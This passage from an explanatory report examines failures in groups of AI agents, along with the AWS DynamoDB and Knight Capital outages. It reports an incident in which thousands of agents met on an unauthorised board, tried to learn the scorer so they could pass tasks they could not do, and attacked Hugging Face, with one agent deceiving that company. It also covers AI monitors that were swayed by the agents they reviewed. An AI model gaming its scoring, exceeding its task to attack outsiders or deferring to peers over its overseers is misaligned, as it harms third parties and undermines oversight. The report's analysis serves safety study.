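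The 17.2 figure also isn't really evidence of cascades, because independent agents never exchange messages and so can't pass errors to each other. They make the same errors separately, and the final step doesn't remove any of them. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between arrangements, and wasted effort explained the results better.

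A coordinator helped a great deal when the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The success rate there rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a group with a coordinator. In Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could see, and a third to do the crafting. Groups with a coordinator also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

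The nine models in this study are no longer new. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models did better overall, but adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. If that pattern holds, groups of newer models will be worth using on fewer tasks. That wouldn't mean these groups are worse at catching errors.

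Other studies support the idea that a well-placed check helps. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, using eight configurations of three models on three benchmarks. Accuracy was much higher when the agents used structured handoffs than when they just passed work along. The models also had different strengths, so one that planned well was not necessarily the best critic.

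Agents sometimes check each other without being told to. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file for her. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their emails, and both posted summaries of their recent work. Doug read Mira's, recognised the request and warned that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then decided to stop complying. Both agents ran on the same model, but Doug could correct Mira because it had already judged the same request differently.

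A second agent is a much weaker check when it relies on the same source as the first. Another tester emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email. But they confirmed the owner's identity by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, then took each other's agreement as reassurance. If the warning had been true, both would have trusted the impostor. Agents running on the same model may also share blind spots even when their sources differ.

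### Decisive facts that don't get through

A group of agents can also fail because it doesn't use correct information that only one of them has. Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know that the first is cheaper and delivers faster, but only one knows that it recently failed a safety inspection. If that agent doesn't mention the inspection, or gives way when the others repeat that the first supplier is cheaper, the company signs with the wrong supplier.

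Anthropic used a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists use to study human groups, to test whether agents combine what they know. Four agents discussed two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but facts held only by individual agents showed that the other was better. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups on Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36% in groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had enough information between them but failed to combine it.

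The low scores are about what chance would produce, or worse. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would vote for the better option 31% of the time (5 cases in 16). Because the task is designed to mislead the group, the 17% figure applies to cases where one agent's information ought to change the outcome, which are presumably the cases for which a deployer wanted several agents. It is not an estimate of how agents do in ordinary decisions, where the facts that everyone knows usually favour the right answer.

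This fault rarely appears in counts of failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 0.8% of failures to withheld information and 1.9% to ignored input. The fault may be rare on such tasks, which often give every agent the information it needs. It is also hard to spot in a record, because a reader has to know what an agent left out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a clear case, in which one agent held the correct minority view and dropped it after criticism from its peers.

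Evidence on whether newer models fix the problem is mixed. Mythos 5 scored far above the other models, and with 400 episodes the gap is much too large to be luck. But this is only one model, tested by the company that made it. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite trend. Larger models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while smaller ones stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to capable models defending mistakes more persuasively. Both findings could be true, since persuasive agents would help when they argue for the decisive fact and do harm when they argue for an early error.

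Anthropic also tested for the opposite fault, misplaced trust. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the lies by comparing reports. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct decisions, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An honestly mistaken scout would mislead an agent in the same way, so the test is also relevant to a deployer whose agents don't lie.

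Telling the agents to be more sceptical would probably help with the scouts but hurt the supplier decision, where the group needs to believe one agent against all the others. Anthropic likewise says that raising or lowering trust corrects one fault and worsens the other. The agents need a way to decide whom to believe about what, such as a record of which colleagues have been right before, or access to the document behind a claim.

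## Identical agents that make the same mistake together

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice in similar situations, so they tend to be right and wrong together even if they never communicate. This makes a record of which agents have been right before less useful. Agents that can see each other may also imitate one another. Keeping them apart prevents imitation, but it doesn't stop them from making the same choice independently.

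### Thirty requests a second

Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs to the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

It makes sense for an agent to send requests often if no other agent does. Suppose 30 agents share a system with 1,000 units of capacity a second. Checking a request uses 1 unit and running a job uses 100. Each agent's share of the jobs matches its share of the requests.

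| Behaviour | Requests a second | Jobs a second in total | Jobs a second for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 agents ask once a second | 30 | 9.7 | 0.32 |
| One agent asks 30 times, the rest once | 59 | 9.4 | 4.8 for the fast agent, 0.16 for the others |
| All 30 agents ask 30 times a second | 900 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The one fast agent gets about 15 times as many jobs as before, while the total hardly falls. If every agent speeds up to get this gain, the system spends nine-tenths of its capacity on checking requests, and each agent gets about a tenth of the jobs it had at the start. An agent that then slowed down alone would get almost no jobs. A single deployer gains nothing from this competition, since all the jobs are its own.

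A mixed group of agents would have the same incentive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the flood came from the agents being alike. But similarity probably makes such a flood more sudden. A system that can cope with a few greedy users may fail if all of them become greedy at once.

Names are better evidence that agents are alike, because an agent gains nothing by picking the same name as another. In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". At least 153 of the 435 pairs of agents, or 35%, therefore chose the same name. If each agent had picked at random from 100 suitable names, only about four pairs would have matched. A name clash is usually a small nuisance, but this result gives no reason to expect that the agents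 would have differed more on an important decision.

Other groups did make the same larger choices. When Anthropic asked agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a compiler that could compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by following rays of light. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated game that rewards players for cooperating, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

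Anthropic says that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context, meaning all the input the model has when it acts. It expects agents outside the experiments to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude. That may be true of agents from many owners that meet on the internet, but it is less reassuring for a single deployer, which may well start many agents with the same model and instructions, much as in the experiments.

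### Different companies, same wrong answers

A deployer could try to avoid this by buying models from several companies, but models from different companies also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how hundreds of models had answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

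The researchers took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. They excluded the other questions because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which makes agreement by chance rarer.

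| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone, so it also helps to compare pairs of models. The researchers' regression estimates that when two Helm models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they come from different companies and 62% if they come from the same one. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer adds 6.6 percentage points and having the same underlying architecture adds 7.6. Changing supplier therefore reduces the agreement, but most of it remains.

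On Helm, accuracy matters more to how often two models agree than whether they come from the same company. If two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74% agreement. A deployer that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence than from two mediocre models. This may be partly because good models' few remaining errors are mostly on questions that mislead almost everyone or whose official answer is wrong.

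Models from different companies can also be near-duplicates. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) also found correlated errors between models, though it isn't a replication because it used forecasts instead of multiple-choice questions. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. The results barely changed when questions whose answers the models might have seen in training were excluded. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

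A deployer gains less from averaging three models' answers when the models' errors are more correlated. If the three have equally large errors, averaging shrinks the typical error by about 8% at a correlation of 0.77 and by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison with humans is only approximate. Surprising events also push up the correlation for any set of forecasters. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction without having reasoned badly.

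### Votes and second opinions

Correlated errors undermine the common practice of having several agents vote. In the earlier example, a firm pays an invoice only when three agents approve it. If each agent wrongly approves 10% of bad invoices and their errors are independent, all three approve the same bad invoice 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If they always make the same errors, this happens 10% of the time, and the second and third agents add expense without catching any more bad invoices.

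Copies of a model usually fall in between, because models choose their words partly at random and so make some slips in one run but not another. Voting removes many of these slips but not the errors that come from a shared misunderstanding. If half of each agent's wrong approvals have a common cause, all three approve about 5% of bad invoices, and adding a hundred more copies would not bring the rate below 5%. A risk estimate therefore needs to use the effective number of independent agents rather than the number that voted.

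Agents can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer, which makes an unreliable vote look convincing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had missed half the questions independently, the chance of all 37 missing any given question would have been about 1 in 137 billion. The models also picked the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and on some questions all 37 picked the same one. A deployer that used agreement to judge which answers to trust would have trusted those most. A few of the 160 questions may have a faulty official answer, but on the rest no vote among these models could have produced the right answer.

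Review by another model has a similar weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a judge that marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same error, so it overrated weaker models, in some cases especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

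An agent reviewing the work of another agent that runs on the same model is likely to share more of its misunderstandings than other reviewers would. The review can still be useful, because a reviewer that runs the code or opens the original invoice can catch an error it would have made itself. Doug corrected Mira, for example, although both ran on the same model.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

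Agents that can see each other copy one another's errors as well as making their own. The largest known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program by using one specified flaw. The test's makers hadn't intended this to be impossible for any of the programs, but they estimate that it is for 30 to 40% of them.

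METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had met on an unauthorised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

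The direct victim was Hugging Face, a separate company whose systems the agents entered. OpenAI also paid for what its agents did:

- On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents made one of its internal services fail. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations over the next few days while it investigated and fixed a security problem.
- After the attack it withdrew the internal model, even from its own researchers.
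- Its staff spent time investigating the attack and collecting data for METR, whose team spoke with nine researchers in some depth.
- It let the investigators use its models free of charge, and METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of credit.

The outage resembles the job-queue experiment, because a service that could handle ordinary use failed when very many agents used it at once. The attack is a less typical accident because many of the agents recognised that it was outside their task and went ahead, although nobody at OpenAI wanted it and no outsider caused it.

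### Agents that cite their peers

Some agents gave the behaviour of others as a reason to carry on. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Early in the attack, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Participation rose quickly once an agent confirmed a first success. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

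Such a jump looks like imitation, but news of a success is also a practical reason to join. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
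| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Between 25 and 46 of the 100 therefore had at least one of the two reasons that involve other agents, depending on how many had both. Neither reason is quite the same as treating other agents' behaviour as permission. METR quotes an agent that did this but doesn't count how many did. The safest reading is that nearly all the agents joined because they expected to gain something, and that other agents' example removed a reason to hold back for at least some of them.

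The records show deference more clearly than imitation. One agent promised to risk failing its own task for the sake of an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective." It then tried to postpone the experiment, but another agent pressed it to keep its word and it apparently gave in. Deference also restrained an agent that wanted to email a real person for access to data. It first asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. More objections could probably have restrained more of the group, but few agents objected and none tried to alert a person. The investigators found only one agent that refused on ethical grounds to take any part in the attack.

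These findings depend heavily on AI reviewers, because the records were far too long for people to read in full. The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents under investigation, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had deceived Hugging Face about a harmful submission, and the reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second reviewer, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors, but it didn't test whether a different model would have done better. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recommends using monitors from a different family of models, since whatever causes one copy to make a mistake is likely to affect others.

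### Copying or coincidence

When many agents hold the same false belief, it is hard to tell whether they copied it or reached it separately. The agents on the board believed that the scorer would check their full records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats this as cultural transmission, in which an early agent passed on its findings together with its misreading of the scoring, and later agents accepted both. That fits at least one recorded handover, when an agent gave its notes to a successor with more of its budget left. But the agents based their belief about the scoring on the research paper that introduced the test, and copies of one model could easily misread the same paper in the same way independently.

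In one minor case, METR could trace an idea closely enough to see agents both arrive at it independently and copy it from each other. The board had become so crowded that an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later a second agent created a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and adopted the idea within minutes. If METR had only counted mailboxes, it would have attributed them all to copying.

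How the false belief arose affects what a deployer could have done to prevent the waste. If it spread by copying, removing the board would have confined it to a few agents. If each agent got it from the paper, many would have held it even without the board, but a sentence in the instructions explaining the scoring might have prevented it.

### Did the group change its members?

The same problem arises with the attack as a whole, since the group may have led agents to do things they would not have done alone, or it may have gathered agents already inclined to misbehave. Anderson thinks the group made the agents' behaviour worse, and that the idea of continuing because others had begun seems to have spread from agent to agent. He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so its members were an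 unusual group from the start. They may have been easy to influence because their peers' example justified what they were doing anyway.

The agents on the board could easily have been an unrepresentative group. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were just 6% of them, and most had impossible tasks. The investigators' records cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of similar agents that never found it. But this selection can't easily explain the rise from about 20% to over 90%, because most of the agents that joined in were already on the board. Selection better explains why these agents were willing to cheat than why they all turned to the same target within a few hours.

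The selection explanation also overlaps with correlated error. If hundreds of copies respond to an impossible task by looking for a way to cheat, they have already made the same bad choice separately. The board then let them combine their efforts. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks and letting a random half of them see a board.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News in *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) that such a group resembles a colony of bees and might be better viewed as having a single mind. The detailed record fits this comparison poorly. Although the agents shared aims and habits, they overwrote each other's work and complained about it, one accidentally impersonated another, and one announced a risky plan but gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

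Anderson reports OpenAI's explanation that it had trained models to work as subagents under a coordinating agent, which taught them to defer to other agents. He considers this less worrying than the alternative explanation, that models learned from training on hard tasks that joining forces is generally useful. A developer could adjust one kind of training more easily than it could change a lesson learned across many kinds. OpenAI had also turned off some of its normal safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agents would do anything similar.

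### The same model alone and in a group

Experiments can rule out selection by running the same model alone and in a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy of agents that emailed each other wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a project manager and several coders built software. The researchers compared each group with a single agent doing the whole task.

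Groups of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers measured ethics against the principles Anthropic had published for its models. Single agents refused some of these tasks, but the refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores. With the refusals excluded, the single agents' proposals still scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who rated a sample without knowing where each proposal came from also preferred the single agents' proposals, rating them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups' proposals.

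This is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but imitation doesn't seem to be the main cause. The manager split each task into pieces, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics. Some agents with a wider view objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections had no effect on the final proposal. In the software team, one agent asked another to approve a news recommendation method that favoured misinformation. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

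The researchers based the consultancy tasks on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against businesses, so a client that followed a bad proposal might face similar action. However, the cases in the experiment were invented, and nobody acted on the agents' advice.

Not every model behaves worse in a group. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores on the consultancy tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It almost disappeared on a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly showed no such difference, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Better training of the individual model therefore seems to solve much of the problem on some tasks and none of it on others, and a deployer can't tell which tasks are still affected without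 testing the group.

### How easily an idea spreads

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a purer form of contagion, in which an idea leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In one set of tests, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea to the rest. The researchers had another model rewrite these instructions over many rounds to make the idea more contagious. They counted an agent as converted only if its own notes file clearly argued for the idea at the end.

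Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales and wrote code to translate whale calls, a diversion that a deployer would have paid for. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could talk to only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, few ideas spread.

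An idea keeps growing in a large network only if each convert creates more than one new convert on average. If a conversation succeeds with probability p, a convert needs to meet more than 1/p agents, or more than five when p is 20%. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of spread by passing ideas along chains of agents that lost their working memory after each meeting. Many ideas kept spreading but changed on the way, because each agent put them in its own words. A message about the dominance of American technology became one about the importance of the agents' own Linux computers.

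A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, and the researchers conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. This is encouraging because a warning is very easy for a deployer to add. Anderson accepts that the spread they studied is easy to prevent at present, but suggests that the result may be partly due to the difficulty of imitating realistic spread in an experiment.

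The messages on OpenAI's board differed from these ideas in that they offered help with a problem the agents already had and came from agents in the same position. GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful idea in the experiment, but agents on the later GPT-5.6 Sol joined a real attack. A warning about ideas that spread themselves might not make an agent suspicious of a useful tip from another agent. A deployer wouldn't usually want it to, because sharing such tips is much of the reason for letting agents talk. A better test would offer agents help that works but breaks the rules, and measure whether a warning makes them turn it down.

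## Automated processes that disabled their own company: Amazon in 2025 and Knight Capital in 2012

In Amazon's outage of October 2025 and the stockbroker Knight Capital's trading loss of August 2012, ordinary programs following fixed code harmed the company that ran them. Neither case involved a learning system or an attacker. The official accounts of these two failures explain how each step led to the next, whereas METR could only partly reconstruct why OpenAI's agents joined an attack. Amazon wrote its own account, while a regulator wrote Knight's, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

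### What the address records are for

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Outside customers use it, and many other AWS services depend on it. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, which returns the numerical address of a machine to contact. If DNS has no address for that name, the program can't connect, even if every DynamoDB machine is working.

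According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records. They point to load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. The records have to change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine breaks, so AWS updates them automatically. A program called the planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic to send to each. Programs called enactors then change the records to match the plan.

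Each AWS region has three enactors that do the same work in separate groups of data centres. One could keep up alone, but AWS runs three so that updates continue if one stops, since engineers may need the system most during a major outage.

### How a clean-up removed the records in use

Before an enactor starts a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints, the names programs use to reach DynamoDB. One enactor fell far behind on this list in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 October, while the planner kept writing new plans. The timeline below uses illustrative plan numbers.

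| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, then gets held up | Waits for a newer plan | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 3 | Writes plan 110 over plan 145 | Starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Continues down its list | Deletes plan 110 | None |

At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the main endpoint for the region lost all its addresses. The slow enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the enactor wrote its plan. The clean-up also worked correctly, since plan 110 was very old.

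Programmers call this a race condition, a fault where the outcome depends on which of several processes acts first. If the slow enactor had reached the main endpoint before the fast one, plan 145 would have replaced plan 110 and nobody would have noticed.

AWS attributes the slow enactor's lag to "unusually high delays". Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the phrase in a talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An enactor needs a lock, a temporary exclusive right, to change an endpoint. If another enactor has the lock, it waits and tries again. Normally the enactors fail to get the lock about equally often, but this one failed several times in a row and fell further behind each time.

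### Why three enactors were riskier than one

With three enactors, a slow one can still be applying an old plan after a faster one has applied a newer one, and can overwrite the new plan with the old. This could not have happened with a single enactor that finished each plan before starting the next. The engineers knew that old plans could overwrite new ones but considered this harmless, because the next update would soon correct the records. According to Kazuya's transcript, they hadn't considered a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it immediately.

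The lock didn't prevent this either. It stops two enactors from changing the same endpoint at the same moment, but it doesn't check whether the plan is still current. It also contributed to the delay by making one enactor wait repeatedly.

The deletion should have caused only a brief outage, since the enactors would normally have installed another plan. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could go back to it, and the whole update failed if any part of it failed. Since the clean-up had deleted the plan in use, there was nothing to point to, and every update failed. Having three enactors protected AWS against a broken machine, but not against a problem that stopped all three.

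Engineers therefore had to repair the records by hand, and many of their tools depended on a working enactor. The responsible team also received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that directly identified the cause.

According to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about Howard's talk, five mechanisms that AWS had added for reliability combined to cause the failure: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Each was a sensible precaution against a different problem, so a reviewer looking at any one of them alone would probably have approved it. Tests of single agents can similarly miss failures that arise from interactions between agents.

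### Half a day to recover

Engineers restored the records in under three hours, but by AWS's count the whole event lasted more than five times that long.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main regional endpoint loses its addresses |
| 20 October, 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to the DNS records |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the records |
| 2:40 am | The last customers can connect to DynamoDB again |
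| 5:28 am | New virtual servers begin to start again, with limits |
| 1:50 pm | The virtual-server service works normally |
| 2:20 pm | Official end of the event |
| 21 October, 4:05 am | Engineers restore the last affected clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service |

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system checks each physical machine every few minutes and keeps a lease on it, a time-limited record that the machine is under its control. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on machines without a lease.

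When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before they could finish. It put the failed renewals back in the queue and made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines. The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment caused a similar jam.

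The new virtual servers then had to wait for their network settings, because a backlog of those had also built up. A separate process tested equipment before the settings had arrived, wrongly marked some of it as broken and took it out of service. The equipment returned to service when it passed a later test, then failed again. This constant switching overloaded the testing process. Engineers ended the resulting connection errors at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic response to failed tests.

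heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage took down Amazon's own Prime video streaming and Amazon Music, as well as another company's messaging service, Signal. AWS also turned off the planner and enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault, which took until 28 October. AWS's summary gives no figure for financial losses, so the case is much better evidence of how such a failure spreads than of what it costs.

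### Knight Capital's eighth server

The cost is much clearer for Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program running on eight servers, took customers' orders to buy or sell shares and sent smaller orders, called child orders, to stock exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled each customer's order.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the failure back to 2003 (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer's order so that it could stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, if anything switched Power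 Peg on, it would never stop sending child orders.

In July 2012, Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe as long as every server had the new code, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

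When the programme began, seven servers therefore handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth responded to the same flag by starting Power Peg and sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and later paid a $12 million penalty.

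### Missed warnings and a harmful fix

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30 am. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alarms, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. The useful warning at AWS did come as an alarm, but it got lost among hundreds of others.

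After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring tool didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

Knight left the router connected to the market while its staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those seven servers started Power Peg too. Going back to an old version is safe only if that version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it.

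Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday. Knight added safeguards for the system involved, but the SEC found that the firm didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Inconsistent software versions can cause failures even when no one forgets to update a server. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, failed worldwide, disrupting Microsoft's own services as well as its customers'. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a sequence of settings changes across two versions of the control software produced data that the traffic-handling servers couldn't process safely. The servers crashed only in a delayed step, after the data had passed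 every health check and replaced the copy that Microsoft kept as its last known good version.

### The same faults in AI agents

AI agents are especially prone to acting on stale information because they take so long to decide. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes, while its subsequent action often takes only milliseconds. In one of their examples, an agent announces a plan and another sends an accurate correction, but it arrives after a third has already begun work on the original plan.

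The longer an agent waits to act after reading a record, the more likely it is to use an outdated value. If other agents change the record at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). An agent that reasons for two minutes before acting therefore has an 18% chance of using an outdated value, while a program that acts within 10 milliseconds has a chance below 0.002%. If ten other agents each change the record once every ten minutes on average, the slow agent's chance rises to 86%.

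Yang and colleagues probably overstate how many failures begin this way. They trace the whole category of failures between agents in the Cemri study to stale or inconsistent information. But that category includes agents that withhold information or ignore another agent's input, which can happen when every record is up to date. The older remedies may also be hard to apply to AI agents, since *CoAgent* (2026) finds that both standard ways of preventing such clashes are inadequate for them.

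Knight's version problem could recur in a company that updates its agents' instructions one agent at a time. Suppose "close" meant deleting a customer's account in the old instructions but means marking a complaint as settled in the new ones. An agent still using the old instructions would delete the accounts of customers whose complaints had just been resolved. If staff responded by restoring the old instructions everywhere, the other agents would start deleting accounts too.

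Language-model agents would not necessarily do damage as fast as Knight's router did. An agent that reasons for a minute before each step acts far more slowly, so a person watching it might be able to step in. But agents can also write programs that act at machine speed, as those in the job-queue experiment did. Noticing a problem quickly also may not help much if people take a long time to understand it. AWS's engineers began investigating their outage immediately and still took 50 minutes to find its source.

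### Replaying the failure

One advantage of fixed code is that engineers can inspect it after an accident and replay what happened. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt a simplified version of Amazon's fault using only the public account. A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of a system's steps and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule was that the clean-up must never delete the plan in use. The checker found a sequence in which a fast enactor applied plan 4, a slow one then applied plan 3, and the fast one deleted plan 3.

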